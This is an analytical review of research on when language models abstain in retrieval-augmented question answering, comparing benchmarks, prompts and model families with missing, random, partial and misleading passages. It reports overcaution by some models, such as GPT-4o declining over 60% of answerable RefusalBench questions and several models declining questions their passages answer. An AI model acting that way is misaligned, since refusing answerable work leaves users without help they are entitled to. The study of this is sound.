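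When the full Munin software let the Qwen models search repeatedly, read whole papers and use the web, they abstained on only 6.5% and 7.5% of the questions and answered about 87% correctly. Evidently, retrieved text does not make these models abstain when it contains the information they need.

Fischer and colleagues also asked 50 questions with web access switched off, first with the source papers in the collection and then without them. Removing the papers raised abstention from 30% to 86% for Qwen3.6 and from 42% to 92% for Qwen3.8. These results reflect the software as well as the models, because Munin's reading tool must either quote a supporting sentence or report that it found nothing. Before an upgrade that added explicit detection of missing papers, the system correctly abstained on 20% of questions whose source was missing, compared with 67% afterwards.

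### Removing, replacing and padding the passage

In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) tested six models on four sets of questions that normally come with a passage, and changed the passages. SQuAD2 tests reading comprehension on Wikipedia text, and half of its questions have no answer in the passage. QASPER contains questions about computer science papers. PubMedQA and BioASQ contain yes-or-no biomedical questions, though PubMedQA also allows "maybe".

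The researchers supplied the proper passage, removed it, replaced it with one from a random other question, or kept it and added a random one. In every condition, they told the models to answer "Unanswerable" when not sure. They report the results as changes from the proper passage, but the effect of adding text is clearer from comparing no passage with a random one. Their figures give these abstention rates on the answerable questions:

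| No passage → random passage | SQuAD2 | PubMedQA | QASPER | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 60% → 100% | 30% → 96% | 21% → 20% | 3% → 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 49% → 95% | 89% → 99% | 68% → 74% | 11% → 0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 96% → 100% | 0% → 92% | 78% → 68% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% → 84% | 65% → 100% | 84% → 70% | 14% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% → 99% | 78% → 100% | 89% → 82% | 36% → 0% |
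| GPT-4o | 40% → 100% | 92% → 100% | 98% → 94% | 46% → 0% |

On SQuAD2 and PubMedQA, a random passage made every model abstain more, often on nearly all questions. Wen and colleagues write that the same holds for QASPER, but in their results five of the six models abstained slightly or moderately less with a random passage than with none. Most of the models already declined over half of the QASPER questions without a passage, since many of the questions refer to "they" or "this study" and make little sense without the paper.

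On BioASQ, by contrast, random passages reduced abstention. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 68 of the 140 questions correctly, got 8 wrong and abstained on 64. With random passages, it got 47 right and 93 wrong, and never abstained. Random text made the models much more likely to answer "no", for reasons that Wen and colleagues could not explain.

The prompt probably contributed. The BioASQ prompt limited answers to "yes" or "no" before it mentioned "Unanswerable", whereas the PubMedQA prompt listed "Unanswerable" among the permitted answers. When the researchers removed the yes-or-no instruction in runs without passages, abstention on BioASQ rose from 0% to 80% for Flan-T5 and from 3% to 56% for Llama 2, but fell from 36% to 29% for GPT-3.5. They did not repeat this test with random passages, so it is unclear whether the instruction caused the zeros in the last column.

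A random passage is also an unrealistic retrieval error. The unanswerable half of SQuAD2 is more realistic because each question comes with a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer. For example, one question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, but its passage describes a move to Holyrood that year. Averaged over the six models, abstention on these questions was 62% with no passage, 66% with the related passage and 97% with a random one, so on average adding text had a large effect only when the text was obviously irrelevant. The related passage raised abstention for four models and lowered it for two.

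The prompt for runs without a passage omitted the phrase "using following documents", so the instructions changed slightly along with the passages. The QASPER results partly separate these two effects. QASPER's unanswerable questions come with an empty passage, so in the "proper passage" condition the models received the full instruction but no text. Adding a random passage under the same instruction raised average abstention from 75% to 85%, and abstention rose for five of the six models. The change in wording cannot explain this rise, although the rise is smaller than those on SQuAD2.

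Adding a random passage to a good one affected abstention much less than replacing the good one. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, abstention on answerable questions changed by less than seven points on every dataset. Llama 2 was more sensitive, and its abstention rose by 23 points on SQuAD2.

### Permission to use memory

In a third study, *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, models could use either the passages or their parametric memory. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) told five models to give a short answer if they could answer a question and to write "Unknown" if they could not. The closed-book prompt referred to "your internal knowledge", and the prompt with passages to "the given information or your internal knowledge". The two prompts are close to a matched pair under the "answer if you know" standard.

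The researchers took 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and supplied ten Wikipedia passages per question. With passages from their main search method, models gave up on a smaller share of questions in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and question set. On Natural Questions, the share fell from 57% to 27% for ChatGPT, but only from 15% to 13% for GPT-4. Llama 2 7B gave up more often on all three sets, and its share on Natural Questions rose from 7% to 25%.

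Ren and colleagues then varied the passages on Natural Questions while keeping the prompt the same. Only the passages in the second column contained the answer.

| Share of questions given up | No passages | With the answer | Closely related, no answer | Loosely related, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 29% | 16% | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 91% |
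| GPT-4 | 15% | 16% | 39% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7% | 18% | 31% | 50% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 40% | 58% | 77% | 98% |

When the passages did not contain the answer, every model gave up more often as they became less relevant. Random passages raised the give-up rate above the closed-book rate for all five models, as in most of Wen and colleagues' experiments. With closely related passages, the rate rose for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and fell for text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), ChatGPT and Mistral. Mistral's fall is uncertain because another table in the paper puts its closed-book rate at 50%, which would make the change a rise.

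For text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, the closely related passages had the effect that Rashtchian and Juan warned of. Ren and colleagues also ran a separate prompt that required the models to answer every question, which shows how accurate their answers would have been on the questions they did not give up on. On that measure, with the passages added, wrong answers rose from about 24% to 48% of all questions for ChatGPT and from 48% to 73% for text-davinci-003. Scoring required an exact match, so some answers counted as wrong were correct but in a different format, though the same rule applied with and without passages.

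Random passages caused the opposite error. GPT-4 declined to answer 71% of the questions, although it was allowed to answer from memory. When told to answer anyway, it got 34% of all the questions right, almost the same as without any passages. It over-abstained on about 18% of all the questions, meaning that it declined to answer them but got them right when told to answer.

Relevance mattered even when a model wrote the passages from memory. Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT generate roughly ten documents per question. On HotpotQA, these contained the answer for 38% of the questions, compared with 51% for the main search method. Yet the five models abstained on only 8–14% of the questions with the generated documents, compared with 37–60% with the search results. The researchers think the generated documents may have raised confidence because they were concise and closely relevant to the question.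 A passage can apparently make a model abstain less without being more likely to contain the answer.

The study also asked models to judge afterwards whether their answers were correct. GPT-4 rated 90% of its Natural Questions answers correct without search results and 66% with them. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 84% to 69%. These judgements became more accurate, so Ren and colleagues concluded that retrieval improves a model's awareness of what it knows. Both models also gave up less often with search results, so a fall in abstention is poor evidence that a model has become more confident.

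### Conditions under which abstention rises or falls

The following table sets these results beside those of the earlier comparisons. "Closed-book" gives the range of abstention rates without passages.

| Study | Instruction with passages | Invited to abstain | Passages | Answer format | Closed-book | Abstention with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, large models | Use only the search results | No | Related | Explanation, then answer | 34–100% | Fell |
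| Joren and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Use the document | Yes | Related | Answer only | 8–30% | Fell on one set, steady on the other |
| Yang and colleagues | References "may or may not help" | Yes | Web search results | Few words | 7–82% | Fell for all eight models |
| Ren and colleagues, search results | Use passages or memory | Yes | Related | Few words | 5–78% | Fell in 10 of 15 cases |
| Ren and colleagues, random | Use passages or memory | Yes | Unrelated | Few words | 7–70% | Rose for all five models |
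| Wen and colleagues, SQuAD2 and PubMedQA | Use the documents | Yes | Unrelated | Short answer or yes/no | 0–96% | Rose for all six models |
| Wen and colleagues, BioASQ | Use the documents | Yes, after "only yes or no" | Unrelated | Yes/no | 0–46% | Fell to zero |
| Fischer and colleagues, Qwen models | Not given | Not given | Related abstracts | Multiple choice | 4–23% | Rose for both models |

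The best-supported explanation is how similar the passages are to the question, because Ren and colleagues varied this within one study under a fixed prompt, and results on unanswerable SQuAD2 questions follow a similar pattern. It also fits the falls in abstention in CRAG, where the passages came from a search engine. Search results are usually on topic, so the large rises in abstention with random text are weak evidence about ordinary RAG systems.

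Inviting models to abstain clearly affects how often they do. Xie and colleagues found that telling models that abstaining was valid raised the abstention rate by ten points with search switched on. The word used for abstaining also matters. Wen and colleagues found that, without passages, Vicuna abstained on about 90% of PubMedQA questions when the word was "Unanswerable" and on 9% when it was "maybe". But Yang and colleagues invited abstention both with and without web pages, and all eight models still abstained less with the pages, so an invitation does not determine whether added passages raise or lower abstention.

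None of the three studies in this section gave models the same passages and compared telling them to use only those passages with letting them use memory, so the effect of that instruction has to be inferred across studies. It presumably raises abstention when the passages lack the answer, but Ren and colleagues found very high abstention rates with random passages even without that instruction. The effect of answer format is only partly tested, since Wen and colleagues changed the yes-or-no instruction only in runs without passages. Nobody has asked the same models the LitQA2 questions in both multiple-choice and open form.

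A model's closed-book abstention rate limits how far abstention can fall or rise when passages are added. This rate varies between models within each study, but no researcher controlled it separately. The rate alone does not predict whether abstention will rise or fall. Llama 2 7B abstained on about 7% of questions closed-book both in CRAG and on Natural Questions, but with retrieved passages its rate fell to 0.5% in CRAG and rose to 25% on Natural Questions.

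Similarity does not obviously explain the Munin result, because the abstracts were the closest matches in a collection that included the right papers. GPT-4's rise from 15% to 39% with closely related passages shows that passages can have this effect even when the prompt lets the model use its memory. The Qwen models may have done the same, or they may have followed an instruction to rely on the abstracts. Running the same questions and abstracts with each instruction, one allowing memory and one requiring reliance on the abstracts, would distinguish these explanations.

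## How often models decline when no passage holds the answer, by model family

In a negative rejection test, researchers give a model only passages that lack the answer and count how often it declines. This measures the level of abstention, whereas the earlier comparisons measured how abstention changes when researchers add passages. In published tests, the negative rejection rate ranges from under 7% to about 96%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers built and scored each test, which makes it hard to rank model families.

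### Building and scoring a rejection test

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, a benchmark that includes an early test of this kind. The researchers wanted questions that models could not answer from what they learned in training, so they started from recent news. They had ChatGPT turn each article into a question and an answer, then checked the answers by hand and dropped questions that a search engine would struggle with.

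They then ran a Google search for each question, cut the text of ten web pages into chunks of up to 300 tokens, and kept the 30 chunks that best matched the question. They sorted these chunks and Google's snippets by whether they contained the answer. In the rejection test, the model receives five documents from the group without the answer. There are 300 questions in English and 300 in Chinese.

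The documents come from a search for the question, so they are related to it even when they don't contain the answer. One question asks who will direct the film *Irredeemable*. A document reported that the studio had attached the writer-director Adam McKay to the film, but didn't say that he would direct it. ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese open-weight model, answered "Adam McKay", but the reference answer is Jeymes Samuel. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, the same model gave Germany's total from 2018.

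The researchers prompted models to answer if the documents contained the answer, and otherwise to write one fixed sentence: "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." They counted refusals in two ways, by searching each response for that sentence and by having ChatGPT judge whether the response indicated that the information was missing.

| Negative rejection rate | English, exact sentence | English, judge | Chinese, exact sentence | Chinese, judge |
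|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.67% | 45.00% | 5.33% | 43.33% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.33% | 41.33% | 6.33% | 36.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.00% | 35.67% | 8.67% | 25.33% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.00% | 33.33% | 3.37% | 24.67% |
| BELLE-7B | 5.67% | 32.33% | 5.33% | 13.67% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 9.00% | 25.00% | 6.33% | 17.00% |

When the judge scored the responses, ChatGPT had the highest rates of declining, at 45% in English and 43.33% in Chinese. With exact matching, Qwen-7B-Chat had the highest rates, at 31% and 8.67%. The scoring method therefore affects both the measured rates and the ranking of models.

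Exact matching misses every refusal that a model phrases in its own words. In Chinese, ChatGPT wrote the required sentence for 16 of the 300 questions, while the judge found a refusal in 130 of its responses. Chen, Lin and colleagues concluded from this gap that software cannot rely on the fixed sentence to detect refusals.

A judge model recognizes refusals that don't use the expected wording, but it also has to classify mixed responses. For example, a model may say that the documents do not name the director and then guess anyway. RGB's judge looked for any sign of rejection, so it would probably count that response as a refusal. The judge in EnterpriseRAG, a newer benchmark, is instructed to mark guesses as failures. Refusal rates from different judges are comparable only if the judges had similar instructions.

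The sorting method introduces another error, because a passage can answer a question without containing the reference answer word for word. Joren and colleagues tested a similar check on 115 hand-labelled cases. The precision and recall they report imply that it found no reference answer in 61 cases, and that 15 of those 61 had sufficient context anyway. The share in RGB may be quite different, but any test built this way probably treats some answerable questions as unanswerable, and a model gets no credit for answering them correctly.

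### RGB in 2026

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) reran the English part of this test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini for *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. They tested RGB's original set-up and four versions of GraphRAG, which converts documents into a knowledge graph before the model answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted entities, such as people and organisations, and their relationships from RGB's five documents, and the answering model received this structured summary.

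Models declined most often when the prompt told them to rely only on the supplied information and to decline if it was insufficient. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined 42.66% of the questions and GPT-3.5 declined 33%. With GraphRAG's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined only 12.66%. The two GPT-4o-mini setups differed mainly in their prompts, so the wording probably accounts for most of this 30-point difference.

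The 42.66% rate and the 45% rate from 2023 may not measure the same thing, so their similarity doesn't establish that nothing has improved. Amamou and colleagues adopted RGB's metrics without specifying whether they used exact matching or the judge. They report that GPT-3.5's 33% was better than its result in the original set-up. There, ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, had scored 24.67% by exact matching and 45% with the judge. Only the exact-matching score is below 33%, so the 2026 rates probably come from exact matching or something close to it.

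RGB is also dated, because its questions cover events that were recent when the researchers wrote them, such as the 2022 Nobel Prizes, but that newer models may have seen in training. A model that ignores the distractors and answers correctly from memory fails the rejection test. Both models in the rerun were several generations old by 2026, so the results are better evidence of how prompts affect rejection than of how much models have improved.

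### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the number of passages

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. Instruction tuning takes a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of text, and trains it further to follow instructions and, in most cases, to give responses that people prefer.

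The researchers tested the models on 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, giving them between one and ten Wikipedia passages per question. They told the models to extract the answer from the passages, or to respond "NO-RES" if none contained it. They counted only "NO-RES" as a refusal.

The base models seldom used the code for declining to answer. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 used it for 30.23% of the TriviaQA questions whose single passage lacked the answer. The instruction-tuned Mistral reached 42.98% on Natural Questions with one passage, while Falcon's rates were close to zero, and exactly zero in some settings. Cuconasu and colleagues attributed Falcon's low rates to its difficulty following instructions of any kind.

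Declining more often lowered accuracy. With one passage, Llama 2's base version answered 55.85% of all TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 32.59% for the instruction-tuned version. When the passage did not contain the answer, the base model often gave a correct one from parametric memory, which broke the "NO-RES" instruction to decline but raised its score. Removing that instruction raised the instruction-tuned version to 47.29% and the base version only to 58.09%, which closed more than half of the gap between them.

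Llama 2 and Mistral declined to answer less often as the number of passages grew. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 showed the sharpest drop, declining to answer in 45.16% of the Natural Questions cases with five passages and 13.46% with eight. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the extra passages may contain more distractors, or that a longer prompt may weaken the effect of the instructions.

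The two percentages cover slightly different questions, because the three extra passages sometimes contain the answer. The retriever's success rates imply that about 1,406 questions lacked the answer with five passages and about 1,218 with eight. Llama 3 declined roughly 635 of the first group and 164 of the second. Even if it had declined all of the roughly 188 questions that left the group, with unchanged behavior it would still have declined about 447 of the remaining 1,218, or 37%. The change in questions therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

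A larger problem is that Llama 3 was not working properly in this condition. The researchers ran it without its chat template, the special markers used in its training to separate instructions from responses. With fewer than four passages, the model produced random text. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 15.73% with five passages to 51.90% with eight, so the change went well beyond its willingness to decline. With the template, it declined about 34% of the time on average and showed no comparable fall. The drop from 45.16% to 13.46% is real, but it is weak evidence of how a correctly configured model reacts to three extra passages.

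Exact matching could also have lowered some refusal rates in this study. On Natural Questions, the researchers cut off every response after 15 tokens. Llama 2 with its chat template tended to begin with phrases such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which use up most of that limit. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was only 3.36% with one passage, and it rarely produced the refusal code. Some of its refusals may have been cut off before the code appeared.

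All models in this study ran at reduced precision (4 bits per weight) to save memory, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. The results are most useful for comparing versions of the same small model.

### RefusalBench

A different way to get unanswerable questions is to damage answerable ones. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) began with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all of their leading models answered correctly from the proper passage. They then had several language models rewrite the question or the passage according to 176 recipes in six categories:

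- the wording becomes ambiguous;
- the passage contradicts itself;
- a necessary fact is missing;
- the question assumes something false;
- the passage has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income;
- the question asks for an opinion or prediction that facts cannot settle.

Each recipe is also mild, medium or strong. A mild change should leave the question answerable, but a medium or strong one should make a careful model decline. Rewritten cases entered the benchmark only if all the language models approved them, which left 1,600 single-passage cases. The researchers built another 1,506 cases from GaRAGe, a benchmark that supplies several documents per question. A human expert accepted 93.1% of the cases sampled from the first set and 88.3% from the second, so a noticeable minority may be faulty.

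Models had to either answer or give a refusal code for the problem, such as missing information or a contradiction. The main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model chose the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on single passages, at 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored highest on the multi-document set, at 47.4%.

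These percentages are lower than the same models' negative rejection rates because a model got no credit for declining for the wrong reason. The difference is large for GPT-4o, which failed to decline only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have declined (a negative rejection rate of about 96%) but often misidentified the problem.

GPT-4o achieved this rate by declining almost everything that looked doubtful, including more than 60% of the questions that were still answerable. The researchers had deliberately added mild flaws to those answerable questions, so GPT-4o would presumably decline fewer ordinary ones. Across the leading models, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation −0.78). A model that declined every question would have a perfect negative rejection rate, so the rate means little without a measure of over-abstention.

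Muhamed and colleagues found that models handled missing information, the category closest to RGB's test, much better than the other categories. Part of this success may come from a general tendency to choose the code for missing information. Models also chose it when the passage was ambiguous or had the wrong level of detail, and they used it in about a quarter of all their responses to the single-passage cases.

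Two features of the test may have raised the scores. The prompt lists refusal codes, which may encourage a model to look for a reason to decline more than RGB's single sentence does. DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were also among the models that wrote and approved the altered questions. This could have given them some advantage, although rewriting a passage to create a flaw is a different task from recognising the flaw later.

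### EnterpriseRAG

Models declined much less often in *EnterpriseRAG*, a benchmark that Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built at the Chinese telecoms company China Mobile. They started with 491 real Chinese-language queries from company systems, covering energy, medicine, law, finance, Communist Party administration and web search. To each query they added long instructions, with an average of about eight requirements on matters such as the model's role, the response format and the use of evidence. One of the resulting sets contains 227 cases in which the retrieved documents are on topic but don't contain enough evidence for an answer.

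Claude Opus 4.5 declined most often among 13 models, with a negative rejection rate of 42.7%. The open-weight Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in only 6.6% of cases, or 15 of 227. Miao and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the other 93.4% as hallucinations, because the judge's instructions treat any answer from the model's own knowledge as a failed refusal, even if it is true. The queries came from real users, so models must have known some of the answers.

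It is also unclear how often the prompts included an instruction to refuse. About 70% of the cases included at least one rule about handling evidence, but that rule might have concerned citations or conflicting sources rather than missing information. Cases with these rules had significantly higher rejection rates for only two of the 13 models. Miao and colleagues infer that instructions do little to help models recognise missing evidence. However, they did not assign the rules at random, and comparing cases with and without any evidence rule is a weak test of one particular instruction. The thirty-point effect of the prompt in the RGB rerun is evidence against their inference.

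Only 12 of the 227 cases occurred naturally in the company's records, and the researchers constructed the other 215. They found similar results for natural and artificial cases in another part of the benchmark, on contradictory documents, but this does not establish that their artificial gaps resemble real ones.

The scoring looks fairly stable. For each of four tested models, three judge models gave rates within about two points of each other. The main judge matched the human labels 87% of the time on a set of 50 cases. At that level of agreement, all three judges could share an error of several points, but not one large enough to turn a rate of 10% into 40%.

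GPT-4o declined about 96% of RefusalBench's unanswerable single-passage questions, while the later GPT-4.1 declined 10.1% of those in EnterpriseRAG. GPT-4.1 may be less cautious, but a gap that large more likely reflects differences between the tests. In RefusalBench, the model gets a short question and a list of reasons to decline. In EnterpriseRAG, it has to produce a finished piece of work in a set format, and it can satisfy most of the instructions by filling in the missing information with something plausible.

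Rates vary just as widely among Alibaba's Qwen models, so no single figure can describe how often Qwen or GPT models decline. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate of 6.6% is among the lowest recorded, but the newer Qwen models in the Munin study declined roughly nine in ten questions when the source papers were removed, helped by a tool that reported when it had found nothing.

### Declining questions that the passages do answer

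A better design gives a model the same question with and without its evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer them from what it learned in training. Each question comes with one to three passages that contain the evidence and several distractors that share its keywords. The researchers then removed the evidence and kept the distractors to make 54 matching unanswerable questions. Another six cases have contradictory or incomplete passages, for a total of 114. They also translated the set into English.

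The prompt instructed models to answer from the passages and to say they could not answer if the evidence was missing. Whether models are told to "answer only from the passages" or "answer if you know" makes no difference here, as with Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions, so the main ambiguity in EnterpriseRAG does not arise.

On the answerable questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 21.3% and Qwen3-235B 12.0%. These rates correspond to 28, 23 and 13 out of 108, so they seem to combine the Japanese and English versions of the same 54 questions. The difference between Claude and Llama could easily be chance. Qwen's lower rate is more likely to be real, although repeating questions in a second language gives weaker evidence than asking 108 separate ones.

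The proprietary model declined about as many answerable questions as a small open-weight model, and Qwen, a large open-weight model, declined about half as many. Qwen's lower rate is not necessarily better, since it might also have answered more of the unanswerable questions.

Some of these refusals may not be over-abstention, because many of the questions require the model to read a table with merged cells, do arithmetic or combine facts from several passages. A small model that declines because it cannot work out the answer is behaving sensibly. This may explain a good part of the 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but excessive caution seems the more likely cause for a model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.

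### Open-weight and proprietary models

In the abstract of the first version of *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues reported that proprietary models answer well when the context is sufficient but often give wrong answers instead of abstaining when it is not. They reported that open-source models often give wrong answers or abstain even when the context is sufficient. In the revised abstract, they describe the same contrast as one between larger and smaller models.

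The revision was sensible, because the only open-weight model in the main comparison, Gemma 2 27B, was also the smallest. A licence doesn't directly affect how a model responds to a passage, so if open-weight models differ as a group, the cause must be something that tends to go with the licence, such as size, age or training.

Both abstracts also leave open which group is better at declining. On the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, the four models gave wrong answers at these rates:

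| | Licence | Wrong answers | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 40.4% | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 36.5% | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight | 34.6% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 15.4% | 8 |

Gemma gave slightly fewer wrong answers than two of the proprietary models, but a difference of one to three cases is too small to be meaningful by itself. Only GPT-4o differs clearly from the rest. No model answered more than about 23% of these cases correctly, so GPT-4o must have abstained on at least 60% of them, while Gemini abstained on at most slightly more than half. This fits GPT-4o's very cautious behavior in RefusalBench.

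Gemma's much higher error rate on MuSiQue probably reflects its general trouble with long, multi-step questions more than a particular reluctance to decline.

EnterpriseRAG provides a more recent comparison between models of similar ability. The table shows seven of its 13 models. The last column, used here as a rough measure of general competence, gives the average share of instructions each model satisfied on a separate set of 447 cases with irrelevant documents mixed in. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they respond.

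| | Licence | Type | Negative rejection rate | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | Reasoning | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | Reasoning | 33.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Open-weight | Reasoning | 27.8% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | Standard | 18.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | Standard | 10.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Open-weight | Standard | 9.7% | 80.6% |
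| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Open-weight | Standard | 6.6% | 76.4% |

The three reasoning models satisfied almost the same share of instructions, but the two proprietary ones declined more often than Qwen. Gemini declined in about 13 more cases than Qwen, which could be chance. Claude declined in 34 more, which is less likely to be chance. Among the standard models, however, DeepSeek declined nearly twice as often as GPT-4.1, and the larger Qwen model declined about as often as GPT-4.1. In this table, whether a model is a reasoning model predicts how often it declines much better than its licence does.

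The ranking changes again when documents contradict each other, which is another form of insufficient context. In Miao and colleagues' test of whether models notice a contradiction, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 came first with 44.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, and GPT-4.1 came last with 18.5%. DeepSeek-R1 also led RefusalBench's multi-document set. These results don't support a general advantage for open-weight or proprietary models, though they cover only models from 2025 and earlier.

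### Size and training

Model size explains little more than the licence does, at least within the families that Muhamed and colleagues tested at several sizes. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy on the single-passage set roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. OLMo 2, an open-weight family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. But Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion, even though its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the 4-billion and 7-billion versions. In EnterpriseRAG, Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused only seven more times in 227 cases than the much smaller Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

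A larger model can find and combine evidence better, which should help it notice when something is missing. It also has more parametric memory, which gives it more chances to answer from memory even when told to use only the passages. These effects could partly cancel out, which may be why the pattern differs between families.

The evidence on training is stronger because some comparisons hold both size and licence constant. Cuconasu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally declined more often than their base models. Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo 2 versions trained only on example responses with versions that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The extra training raised refusal accuracy at every size and more than tripled it at 7 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows which training examples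 made the difference.

The effect of reasoning is harder to assess. In EnterpriseRAG, Qwen3-235B-Thinking declined 18.1 points more often than Qwen3-235B-Instruct. But when Muhamed and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before each response, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one point. These results are compatible because the Claude test gave the same model more reasoning, whereas the two Qwen models are separate versions that Alibaba trained differently. Much of the gap between the Qwen models may therefore come from training rather than reasoning.

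## Missing, partial and misleading passages

Most negative rejection tests use passages that contain none of the answer. A search can also return passages that answer only part of a question or clearly support a false answer. Models respond very differently to these failures. One example is the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" and where she was born. The singer was Tami Lynn, from New Orleans.

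| Passages | What they contain | Best response from the passages alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Articles about other songs and singers | Decline |
| Partial | An article that credits Tami Lynn with the song but omits her birthplace | Name Tami Lynn and leave the birthplace open |
| Misleading | An article that credits Anne Archer, born in New Orleans, with the song | "Anne Archer, New Orleans", which is wrong |

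When passages are missing or partial, a careful reader can find the gap by comparing the question with the text. The misleading article has no such gap, and it counts as sufficient context under the definition Joren and colleagues use because it supports a definite answer. A reader would need outside knowledge to catch the error.

### GRAB-RAG: the same questions with missing and misleading passages

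The first half of the question comes from GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used to compare these failures directly. It contains 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Each prompt has five passages, in one of four conditions:

- **Supportive.** All five are passages that support the true answer, with repeats because each question has only one or two of them.
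- **Degraded.** Three are supporting passages and two are distractors.
- **Missing.** All five are distractors that ranked highly in a search for the question.
- **Misleading.** One is a supporting passage in which software has replaced the true answer with a false one of the same type, such as Anne Archer for Tami Lynn. The other four are distractors.

The software could make a clean replacement for only 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items. Setiawan compared missing and misleading passages on those same questions, so differences between questions cannot explain the results.

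The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small and open-weight. The prompts told them to answer using only the passages. In the main test, the prompt also invited them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The models then answered these shares of the questions:

| | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 56.2% |
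| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 89.4% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 90.8% |
| HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini | 0.0% | 13.6% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 27.9% | 89.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 19.4% | 87.0% |

No model answered more than 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. With a misleading passage, the models answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or date and only 3% were correct. The remaining third were wrong in other ways, but the misleading passage must have prompted most of these too, since the models hardly ever answered the same questions without it.

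The supportive column covers all 500 questions in each set, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two. Even so, on Natural Questions the models answered from a misleading passage nearly as often as from true ones. Repetition may explain part of the gap of 13 to 20 points, because the supportive prompts contained the true passage five times and the misleading prompts contained the false one once.

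On HotpotQA, the models abstained much more often when the passage was misleading. Setiawan suggests that changing one name often breaks the chain of facts that these questions depend on, and that a model may notice the inconsistency. A simpler explanation is that many of the misleading prompts may also lack a necessary fact. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, but these prompts appear to contain only one, in its edited form, with four distractors. A model could therefore abstain because of the missing fact without detecting the false one. Natural Questions is thus a better test of how models respond to misleading passages, and the average answer rate there was 63%.

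### Attempts to make the models more careful

Setiawan compared five policies for getting the models to abstain. The last column below covers only questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the second policy, which therefore scores zero by definition.

| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Abstained on questions it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
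| No guidance on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Invitation to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Invitation and step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Search for a contradiction in the passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

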